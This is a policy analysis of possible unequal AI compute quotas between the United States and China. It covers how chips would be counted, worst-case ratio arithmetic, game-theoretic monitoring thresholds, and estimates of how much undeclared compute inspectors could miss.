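# Unequal AI compute quotas between rival states: verification, secrecy and what each side could accept

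## Compute quotas, ratios and inspections

A compute quota is the most AI computing power that a state may hold under an agreement with another state. No two states have such an agreement. The idea is modeled on arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated numerical limits on their missiles and spent years arguing over how to check the count. It appeals to people who worry about AI because the most capable systems need very large numbers of specialized chips, which are physical objects that have to be made in factories and housed in buildings with a great deal of electricity.

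The two states that matter most are the United States and China. The United States has several times as much compute, so a realistic agreement would probably set unequal quotas. How unequal the quotas could be depends partly on how well each government can know how much compute the other has.

### What a quota would count

Compute means the AI chips a state or firm can use and the calculations those chips can perform. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training a model and running it for users. Companies install the chips in data centers, where fast links can join a group of them into one machine, called a cluster.

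Because chips differ in power, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same performance. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips in use and launched the H100 in 2022. The result of the conversion depends on how performance is measured. Nvidia's H20, a chip it cut down to fit US export rules and sold to China, does about 15% as many calculations per second as an H100 but reads its memory roughly a fifth faster, according to the company's published specifications. Calculation speed matters most in training, and memory speed often matters more in running a finished model. A hundred thousand H20s are therefore 15,000 H100-equivalents by one measure and nearly 120,000 by the other. If two governments wrote "H100-equivalents" into a treaty without specifying the measure, they would soon disagree about which one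 to use.

The states would also have to decide what to cap. A cap on all the chips a state holds, old and new, is the simplest limit but the hardest to check, because inspectors need a full inventory, including chips that changed hands years ago.

A cap on yearly production limits only what a state adds to its stock of chips. Inspectors could concentrate on a small number of factories, but the ratio between the two states' stocks would change over time. Suppose one state has 100 and the other 20, each may add 20 a year, and no chip wears out. After five years they hold 200 and 120, and a lead of five to one has shrunk to less than two to one. If chips drop out of use after five years, the two end up level. An equal production cap is in effect a slow concession by the leading state. The states would also have to agree on whose production counts, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced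 chips that American companies design. A cap on American output would have to cover what American firms order abroad.

A cap on the size of any one cluster limits the largest single training job but not a state's total compute. This works only if developers cannot easily spread one job across distant sites. A state could build fifty clusters just under the limit and use them to run a vast number of copies of a finished model. Very large sites are easy to see from outside, but an inspector would still need to know whether neighboring sites were working on the same job.

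The quota ratio is one state's quota divided by the other's. If the United States may hold 100 units of compute and China 50, the ratio is two to one. Quotas of 10 and 5 give the same ratio, but the size of the quotas matters for verification. If China secretly held 5 extra units, it would have a tenth more than a quota of 50 allows, but double what a quota of 5 allows.

### How one state checks another

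A declaration is a state's own account of how many chips it holds, of which types, and at which sites. In an on-site inspection, inspectors from the other state or from an international body visit those sites and compare what they find with the declaration. Inspections can be as limited as counting racks of equipment or as intrusive as reading records of what the chips have computed. National technical means are a state's own ways of watching a rival without its consent, such as satellites and signals intelligence (the interception of communications).

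No verification method can replace the others. An inspector in a declared data center can check whether the declaration is true of that building, but learns nothing about undeclared ones. A satellite image may reveal an undeclared site through its construction work, power lines and cooling equipment, but it cannot show which chips are inside. A state's confidence depends on how much compute could escape both. Suspicion already exists without a treaty. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that many Americans in the field wonder whether China's claimed focus on practical applications of AI is cover for a more ambitious program "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

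### Who has the compute now

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a count of its AI chips, so the available figures come from outside researchers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI clusters, using mostly public reports. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these clusters' computing performance and China about 15%, a ratio of about five to one.

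That ratio is less reliable than it looks. The researchers estimated that their dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and companies or states that prefer secrecy are the most likely to be missing. Small errors in the Chinese share also change the ratio a lot. If the American share is 75%, a Chinese share of 10% makes the ratio 7.5 to 1, while a share of 20% makes it less than 4 to 1. The count is also about twenty months old, and both countries have added a lot of compute since.

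Later evidence on the gap is indirect. After the presidents' November 2026 meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he has an interest in the claim. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, offered somewhat better evidence in the Los Angeles Times. He said that heads of China's top AI laboratories have complained of too little compute, and that some have said they may never catch their American competitors. But the gap in finished models looks small. Chinese state media, in Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cited the 2026 Stanford AI Index for a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models. If that figure is even roughly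 right, an American negotiator could conclude that a modest lead in chips provides very little safety and ask for a wide ratio.

The shares also depend on which country each chip is counted toward. The dataset sorts clusters by location, but Chinese companies can rent America's best chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Those chips may belong to an American firm. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict such remote access. A quota that counted only chips on each state's soil would leave out compute rented abroad, and one that counted chips by user would require inspectors to examine cloud companies' customer records.

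### US–China diplomacy in 2026

Washington already limits China's compute without Beijing's agreement. Export controls bar the sale of the most advanced chips. Bessent, who manages the administration's AI relationship with China, said in November that the best chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. He told a congressional committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Beijing could therefore see an American proposal for unequal quotas as a request to agree to the export controls.

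Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". At the first formal US-China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended. The two sides did agree that November, in Peru, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. American officials, for their part, suspect that China wins easier terms by pleading that it is behind. Some in Washington say this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization.

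Talks resumed in 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin discussions on AI safety. Beijing then confirmed a formal dialogue. By September the argument had moved to whether anyone should slow down. On September 8 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) pointed out that his reasoning rests on a prediction about China, so Chinese cooperation might in principle change the conclusion. But it conceded that the American calculation might stay the same whatever China did.

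Four days later Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development, and for the United States to keep withholding advanced chips from China. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Guo's quoted words attack Amodei's warnings about China and do not mention a slowdown, but many reports took them as a refusal. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) stated as fact that both presidents had rejected one. Official Chinese support for a slowdown is hard to find, however, and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

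A White House fact sheet listed two results of the Washington summit in late September. The first was a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI), in which the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The second was a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

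The incident channel is the closest thing so far to a declaration, though it still falls well short of one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. There would be no inspections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even these limited results might be near the most that relations between the two countries would allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

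In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. On November 20, Trump promised "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but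 offers few results*, 2026). The two are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

As of late November 2026, neither government has agreed to a compute quota or publicly proposed one. The outcomes they have announced concern incidents, testing and human control, and none sets a figure for chips. Private proposals may exist, but there is no public evidence of one.

The public arguments show where a negotiation over quotas would get stuck. Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which would rule out a fixed two-to-one ratio however good the inspections were. Around the start of September, Chinese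 state television published a post that observers widely took as a signal of Beijing's terms. It demanded that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies, and suggested outside audits of firms such as Anthropic. That demand concerns AI models rather than chips, but it would carry over easily, because if inspectors are to enter Chinese data centers, Beijing will want them in American ones too. It remains unclear which ratios each government could accept at each level of inspection, and which government would lose more from inspection, in exposed secrets as well as in money.

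## How confidence in a rival's compliance changes the ratio a state will accept

A quota ratio describes what two states have promised to hold, but military planners judging whether that promise is good enough also allow for what the other state might be hiding. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010), published while Washington and Moscow were finishing a new nuclear treaty, lists lower "prudent worst-case estimates" by planners as a possible benefit of inspection. Planners would make the same kind of estimate about chips, and it would affect which ratio their government could sign.

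### The worst-case ratio

Suppose a leading state, A, has a quota Q_A and a weaker state, B, has a smaller quota Q_B. Each also has a hidden margin, h, which is the largest amount of undeclared compute it could hold without the other side finding it in time to respond. Each state calculates its worst-case ratio by adding the rival's hidden margin to the rival's quota. It adds no margin to its own quota because it knows its own stock.

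B then accepts an agreement only if

Q_B / (Q_A + h_A) ≥ B's minimum

and A accepts only if

Q_A / (Q_B + h_B) ≥ A's minimum.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published the minimum ratio it would accept. The American minimum would come from the fear, which underlies the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, that other countries could use any limit on American companies to catch up or pull ahead. The Chinese minimum would depend on how much inferiority Beijing can tolerate, which is not much if Salib is right that China will not accept permanent second place.

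With quotas of 100 for A and 50 for B, A has 2.0 times as much compute as B. If B secretly holds another 20, that ratio falls 29%, to 1.43 (100/70). If A hides the 20 instead, B's compute as a share of A's falls 17%, from 0.50 to 0.42 (50/120). The leading state loses more from the same amount of hidden compute because 20 units are a larger addition to B's smaller quota.

This gives the leading state a reason to demand stricter inspection of the weaker one. To hold its own loss to 17%, A would need inspectors who could find any hidden stock in B larger than 10 units, while B could hold its loss to the same level even if inspectors missed 20 units in A. B's negotiators would surely point out that this is a double standard in numbers of chips.

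The asymmetry vanishes if hidden margins are proportional to quotas. If each state could hide 20% of its quota (20 for A and 10 for B), both worst-case ratios would fall by the same 17%. Whether proportional or equal margins are closer to the truth depends on where the undeclared chips would be. If inspectors overlook one chip in fifty when they check declared inventories, a state with twice the quota can hide twice as many chips that way. But chips could also be hidden at secret sites, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, puts the size of the sites that searchers cannot rule out at 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size is about as hard to find whatever quota its owner has. Equal margins therefore look like the better assumption for secret sites, provided the two states are equally good at hiding them, which they may not be.

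Nuclear arms control offers a partial parallel. A 2021 essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued that a treaty that included China and covered smaller, more mobile weapons would need stricter verification than New START, the 2010 treaty, because such weapons are easy to hide. The arithmetic above would add a second reason, since China also has fewer of them.

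Low confidence can leave no ratio that both states would accept. Suppose, with invented minimums, that A insists on at least 1.5 times B's compute and B insists on at least 0.4 times A's. If A's quota is 100 and neither can hide anything, any quota for B between 40 and about 67 satisfies both. If each could be hiding 20 units, A will accept at most about 47 for B and B will demand at least 48, so they cannot agree even if neither is cheating. With A's quota doubled to 200 and the same 20 units possibly hidden, any quota for B from 88 to 113 would satisfy both. Negotiators could therefore use larger quotas to make up for weaker inspection.

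### Finding a violation in time

The words "in time to respond" in the definition of the hidden margin come from American nuclear practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials in the 1970s judged a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. The Reagan administration thought this standard too weak because it believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even where it gained no military advantage, and that tolerating this would harm the United States politically. Its own standard, "effective verification", covered those lesser violations too.

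The two standards were similar in practice. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, testified in 1988 in support of the INF Treaty, which banned a class of medium-range missiles. He promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would have a real prospect of noticing if the Soviets deployed a militarily meaningful force for any period.

Under this test, inspectors only have to find a stock of chips that is large enough to matter, and find it within the response window. That window runs from the start of a violation until the other side can no longer recover from its loss. If B installed 20 undeclared units and American inspectors needed two years to notice, the question would be whether the United States could still restore its position by then.

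The length of the window depends partly on how fast the victim can build. The United States could answer a violation by dropping its own cap and ordering more chips. China cannot buy the best chips and makes weaker ones at home, so it would probably take longer to make up the same loss and would need an earlier warning. In the 100-to-50 example, twenty hidden American units change the ratio less than twenty hidden Chinese units would, but Beijing would have less time to respond. China could reasonably ask for strict inspection too, though for a different reason from the American one.

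Confidence can also grow over the life of a treaty. Before START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the United States did not know exactly how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had produced, and it worried that some would go uncounted. After fifteen years of counting it worried much less, partly because any missile hidden since 1991 would by then have been old and badly maintained. Chips should lose their value faster than missiles, since newer models overtake them within a few years. A secret stock left over from before an agreement would therefore matter less over time, unless the state also had a secret source of new chips.

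A government wants more confidence in a rival's compliance when it thinks the rival is more tempted to cheat. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, another agreement on strategic warheads, contained no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading it because both were planning the same cuts anyway. That reasoning would not apply to a cap on AI compute, which both governments would otherwise be racing to exceed.

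### How much monitoring is enough to deter cheating

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified that temptation. He wanted a way to test plans like the one in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040. His model concerns a pause in capability research, so it fits a compute quota only roughly. Both states keep adding chips and doing safety research, but neither may make its best AI systems more capable. Either could secretly resume capability research.

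The leading state starts six months ahead. If it stops and the weaker state does not, the weaker state needs 12 months to catch up. This takes longer than six months because, in Gan's calibration, 81% of the weaker state's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and that source shrinks as the gap closes. The leading state therefore has 12 months to respond, assuming it can restart its own program at once.

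The payoffs come next. Each state gets a value of 1 from surviving and a further 4 from strategic control, which the two split equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Active development costs a state 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. The results are:

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
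- If one advances secretly and the other never answers, the cheat gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other state gets 0.6.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so they race.

A state that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if the monitors miss it. If they catch it within the response window, the other state restarts, and both end up with the racing payoff of 1.0. With a probability p of detection, cheating yields 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average, which falls to 2.5, the payoff for complying, when p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitors can therefore deter cheating even if they would catch only about one cheat in three. Gan measures monitoring by how many findings per month it would produce against a cheat, and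 a 32% chance of detection over a 12-month window requires about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding would be 31 months, long after the typical breakout had succeeded.

Deterrence sets the lower bound on monitoring, and each state's gain from a joint pause sets the upper bound. A state gains 1.5 from a pause (2.5 rather than 1.0), so it will refuse any agreement whose monitoring lowers its payoff by more than that. Gan puts this loss at 27 for each finding per month, so neither state will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. An agreement is possible as long as deterrence requires less monitoring than this.

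At the start, the required rate of findings is well below the ceiling. But compute keeps growing (it doubles every six months in Gan), so a secret program that begins later has more of it and closes the gap sooner. The window falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Keeping the chance of detection at 32% in a shorter window takes more findings per month. The requirement reaches the ceiling 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is down to 6.9 months. After that, both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, the end of the period the game covers. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

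In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows during the pause. He does not model a chip quota, but his assumptions imply that if a quota actually froze both stocks, the window would stay open unless undeclared compute closed it.

The most important part of the model for the quota ratio is its comparison of rivals that are more alike. A weaker state that had as much compute as the leader, but was still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither state would pay for that much monitoring at the baseline price, but both would at half the price. These two cases are extremes, however. The weaker state in the main example borrows so heavily that its own research is only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, while the one with equal compute borrows nothing. Gan's formula for a rival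 that relies entirely on its own research can be used to calculate results for the ratios in between, which governments might really discuss. The figures below keep the six-month lag and Gan's other assumptions.

| Leader's compute to the weaker state's | Months to catch up at the start | Findings per month needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 8.0 | 0.048 |
| 2 to 1 | 6.0 | 0.064 |
| 1 to 1 | 4.4 | 0.086 |

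Only the four-to-one ratio fits under the ceiling of 0.056. Moving from that ratio to equal quotas raises the monitoring requirement by about 80%. If this is roughly right, a weaker state that bargains for a more equal quota should expect the leading state to ask for more inspection in return.

A lopsided ratio could also make an agreement harder to sustain. When Gan supposed that the leading state would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the weaker state gained less from cooperating and was more tempted to break out, and the last month at which the agreement could hold fell from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60% it fell to 2.9. Unequal quotas would plausibly tilt a later race in this way, giving the weaker state less reason to comply, but they would also give the leading state more time to respond. Gan calculated the two effects separately, so it is unclear which would be larger.

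A 32% chance of detection is just enough to make a calculating rival with these exact payoffs indifferent between cheating and complying. If the rival cheats, it still succeeds 68% of the time. Nitze was offering the Senate a much stronger assurance. By Gan's formula, a 90% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times the deterrent level and more than three times what either state would pay for. An American negotiator used to the standard of effective verification would probably want a chance closer to 90%.

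Every payoff here is an assumption. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he put on survival and control, and the results change a lot when the inputs do. He also tried much higher risks, taken from a simulation in which a full race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With those risks, the leading state's threat to restart was not believable at first, because racing was more dangerous than letting the rival go ahead, and an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model counts the resources used for monitoring but not the security a state loses when inspectors learn things unrelated to compliance, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason that arms control is rare. Including that loss would lower the ceiling, perhaps by more for one state than for the other. I would therefore put more weight on the link between a shorter window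 and heavier monitoring, which does not depend on the particular payoffs, than on month 18.9, which is not a forecast.

### Whether states care about the ratio

The worst-case formula assumes that a government cares about the ratio between its compute and its rival's, but it might care about the difference instead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American strategy as an effort to widen the "absolute compute gap" with China. With quotas of 100 and 50, that gap is 50, and 20 hidden units change it by 20 whichever state hides them, so the leading state no longer has a special reason to want stricter inspection. It would also much prefer quotas of 100 and 50 to quotas of 10 and 5.

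Washington has already written a ratio into policy. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, rules from January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia's American customers do. This ratio applies only to sales. The article put the US lead in total compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, well above the five to one in the supercomputer data. Chip sales at two to one would steadily erode a lead of that size.

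A government may also want enough compute for a particular purpose, regardless of how much its rival has. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, and want AI that can improve a wide range of industries and services (Chan 2026). If so, Beijing would mainly need to know whether 50 units could run its factories and hospitals. Secret American chips would not affect that, so China would need little inspection of the United States. As Sheehan noted, though, many Americans in the field suspect that this focus is a cover.

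The leading state could have a threshold of its own. Suppose Washington believed that 60 units were enough to train a system it considered dangerous. If China had a quota of 50 and could hide another 20, it could exceed that threshold however many chips the United States had, so a wider ratio would not make up for poor inspection.

Chip counts can mislead in any of these cases. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which AI Frontiers called China's best chip. If a treaty counted chips one for one, and the side with the larger share of a two-to-one quota used H200s while the other used 910Cs, the ratio would be 2.6 to 1 in processing power and 3 to 1 in memory bandwidth. Converting both stocks to H100-equivalents, on an agreed measure, would correct for this.

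No such conversion exists for better algorithms. *America First Meets Safety First*, published by AI Frontiers, cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that beat several top American models with a fraction of their compute. If B found a secret method that doubled what it got from every chip, a two-to-one ratio would in effect become one to one, and inspectors would have no undeclared chips to find. A published method would help both states and leave the ratio unchanged, but it would lower the compute needed for any given capability, so a quota that was safe at signing might later become unsafe. In Gan's calibration, halving the rate at which the weaker state absorbs the leader's ideas adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, compared with only 1.3 months for halving the growth of its research capacity.

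The same worry came up in a forum discussion of *AI 2040*. One critic argued that limits on large data centers would not be enough, because researchers free to publish would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. A defender answered that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and another participant guessed that about 90% of such progress depends on large-scale compute. If that guess is roughly right, a cap on chips would also slow algorithmic progress. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not rely on that guess. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that restricts dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training.

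### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy. They accuse both governments of treating AI as a class of weapons that suits the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg see AI as a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They say the two countries compete over chip time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), skilled people and electricity, and they claim that none of these can be inspected or capped.

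This is a good argument against a treaty that would permit some uses of AI and ban others. It is a much weaker argument against a quota, which limits how much compute a state has, whatever the state uses it for. Because chips are dual-use, a quota demands a larger sacrifice, since a cap on military AI also limits the compute available to hospitals, but the chips are no harder to count. Limiting chips also limits chip time, since a chip can only run 24 hours a day. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares registering and tracking chips under Plan A, the pause plan in *AI 2040*, to the way the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The objection does hold for weights and skilled people, which a chip quota would leave out.

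Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and "the chips already in the wild", and they think good enforcement could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years. If officials can track chips well enough for that, they can track many of them well enough for a quota. Export controls do have the real advantage of needing no Chinese cooperation, but the smuggling and cloud rentals that Dodge and Hochberg cite as proof that a treaty would leak are also ways around export controls.

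The harder part of their case is their expectation that Beijing will sign and cheat while American law holds American companies to the deal, so that h_A is close to zero and h_B is very large. It would be convenient if Chinese planners believed that h_A is close to zero, but they have little reason to. Whether h_B is very large is an empirical question about how much compute China could hide. *How to Catch a GPU* gives the objection some support, since it concludes that if searchers cannot find secret facilities, inspectors monitor only the compute that states choose to show them.

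Better inspection might not change Dodge and Hochberg's minds, however, because they think American and Chinese goals conflict too deeply for any limit to hold. The foreword to Allan Krass's book on verification, which he wrote at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned that arguments about verification often hide disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. During the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts expected Washington to lack the military means or the political will to answer Soviet violations even if it found them. Gan reaches the 32% figure by assuming that the victim restarts as soon as it finds a violation. A quota agreement would need that response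 worked out beforehand, including how many hidden chips would trigger it, and each government would have to believe that the other would carry it out.

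## How much undeclared compute could go undetected

The hidden margins in the examples so far, such as 20 units against a quota of 50, are invented. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published an estimate of how much compute the other could hide. Researchers have estimated how many AI chips exist, how many have a known owner, and how large a data center must be for satellites to reliably identify it. These estimates put rough limits on the margin.

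### Proving that no other chips exist

If China declared 50,000 chips at a site, inspectors could go there and count them, but no single site visit could confirm a declaration that it had no others. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. To prove that it lacks something, a state has to supply a lot of evidence of different kinds, and the other side may still doubt it.

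Chips are harder to hide than, say, research teams, because factories have made a finite number of chips. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of these chips inspectors can account for, the fewer can be left for undeclared use. Suppose factories have supplied a state with 1,000,000 chips, and inspectors find 940,000 of them in declared data centers and reliable records that the state scrapped 40,000 more. Then at most 20,000 are missing, which inspectors can calculate without searching the country. But this limit depends on an accurate production figure. If the factories really supplied 1,050,000 chips, 70,000 are missing, so a 5% error in the total more than triples the number that could be hidden.

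Inspectors would want to start counting at the factory. A registry would give every chip a unique identifier and record its owner and each later sale or transfer. Inspectors visiting a data center could then check the racks against the registry. They could not often examine every one of the world's millions of chips, so they would check each site fully once and return to check random samples.

So few companies supply advanced chips that tracking new ones is plausible. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten for the Existential Risk Observatory, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments tracked every new chip from these firms into a monitored building, searchers would only need to look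 for chips that existed before the agreement began. Purchase records could help find those. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies on such records for some assurance even against classified government programs, on the reasoning that these programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

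Harack and colleagues concede that a secret factory would defeat this accounting, but note that a country has limited money and engineers, and whatever it puts into known factories is unavailable for secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for the most advanced chips today, because the work is too complex and the plant too large. They expect this to change if smaller amounts of compute, or simpler chips, become dangerous.

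### Chips without a known owner

No chip registry exists yet, but outside researchers have tried to estimate how many chips there are and who owns them. *How to Catch a GPU* draws on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

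Tracing a chip to a company is much easier than locating it. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, although it searched only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search could trace many of the 4.5 million chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

That million is a generous upper limit on what one state could be hiding, since many of the chips probably sit in ordinary businesses that never had a reason to announce them. A cautious American planner might still ask what would happen if all of them were in China. If the United States has 15 million chips, about three quarters of the total, and each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, which is a crude assumption, the American lead over China's 1.12 million is 13 to 1. That lead falls to 7 to 1 if China has the missing million as well. If the United States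 has them instead, China's compute falls only from 7.5% to 7% of America's.

### Searching for the buildings

A government that cannot account for chips through records can look for the buildings that house them. Analysts recognize data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, and smaller sites have less of it. The figures below come from *How to Catch a GPU*, which takes the worldwide counts from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

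| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Power | What satellites can show | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of many commercial buildings | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

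The evidence for the 10 MW detection threshold is thin. It comes from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognize data centers in overhead images. The software found every site over 10 MW in the sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they can probably find smaller sites.

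The state that hosts a site can also limit the search. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them. Getting electricity records requires the cooperation of the power companies, although Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think states would share these records more readily than most intelligence because they are less sensitive. Even with full records, a site using 0.1 MW would be one of millions of commercial customers of about that size.

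A state that was trying to hide a site would be harder to catch. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that searchers cannot rule out is for a single facility, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The total a state could hide across all its undeclared sites could be much larger, because satellite searches limit how large each hidden site can be but not how many there are.

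Using many sites would raise the risk of exposure, though. A million chips in sites of under 10,000 each would need more than a hundred sites, each with builders, technicians and suppliers. If each site had an independent 2% chance of being discovered in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one discovery would be 87% with a hundred sites and 18% with ten. This suggests that a state could hide 100,000 chips far more safely than a million, so the number it could hide is probably well below the number of chips without known owners.

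### Tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should mainly track chips. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they assumed the adversary was a determined, well-funded state. Their first reason is that developers are learning to split one training job across distant data centers, so twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each might together do the work of one site with 100,000. A site with 5,000 uses about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would fall below the detection threshold in the satellite evidence.

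Undeclared compute gets harder to find each year as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years. If a quota stayed fixed in H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller buildings.

Inspecting buildings would also take inspectors to many places unrelated to AI. In 2024, when Scher and Thiergart were writing, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI used less than a fifth of the electricity in data centers. The share has probably grown since, but inspecting every medium-sized data center would still cover ordinary business servers and classified government networks. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to monitor. Scher and Thiergart would still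 watch data center construction, because a large undeclared building is evidence that some chips have escaped the count.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of evidence that could each support a finding of compliance:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
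- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

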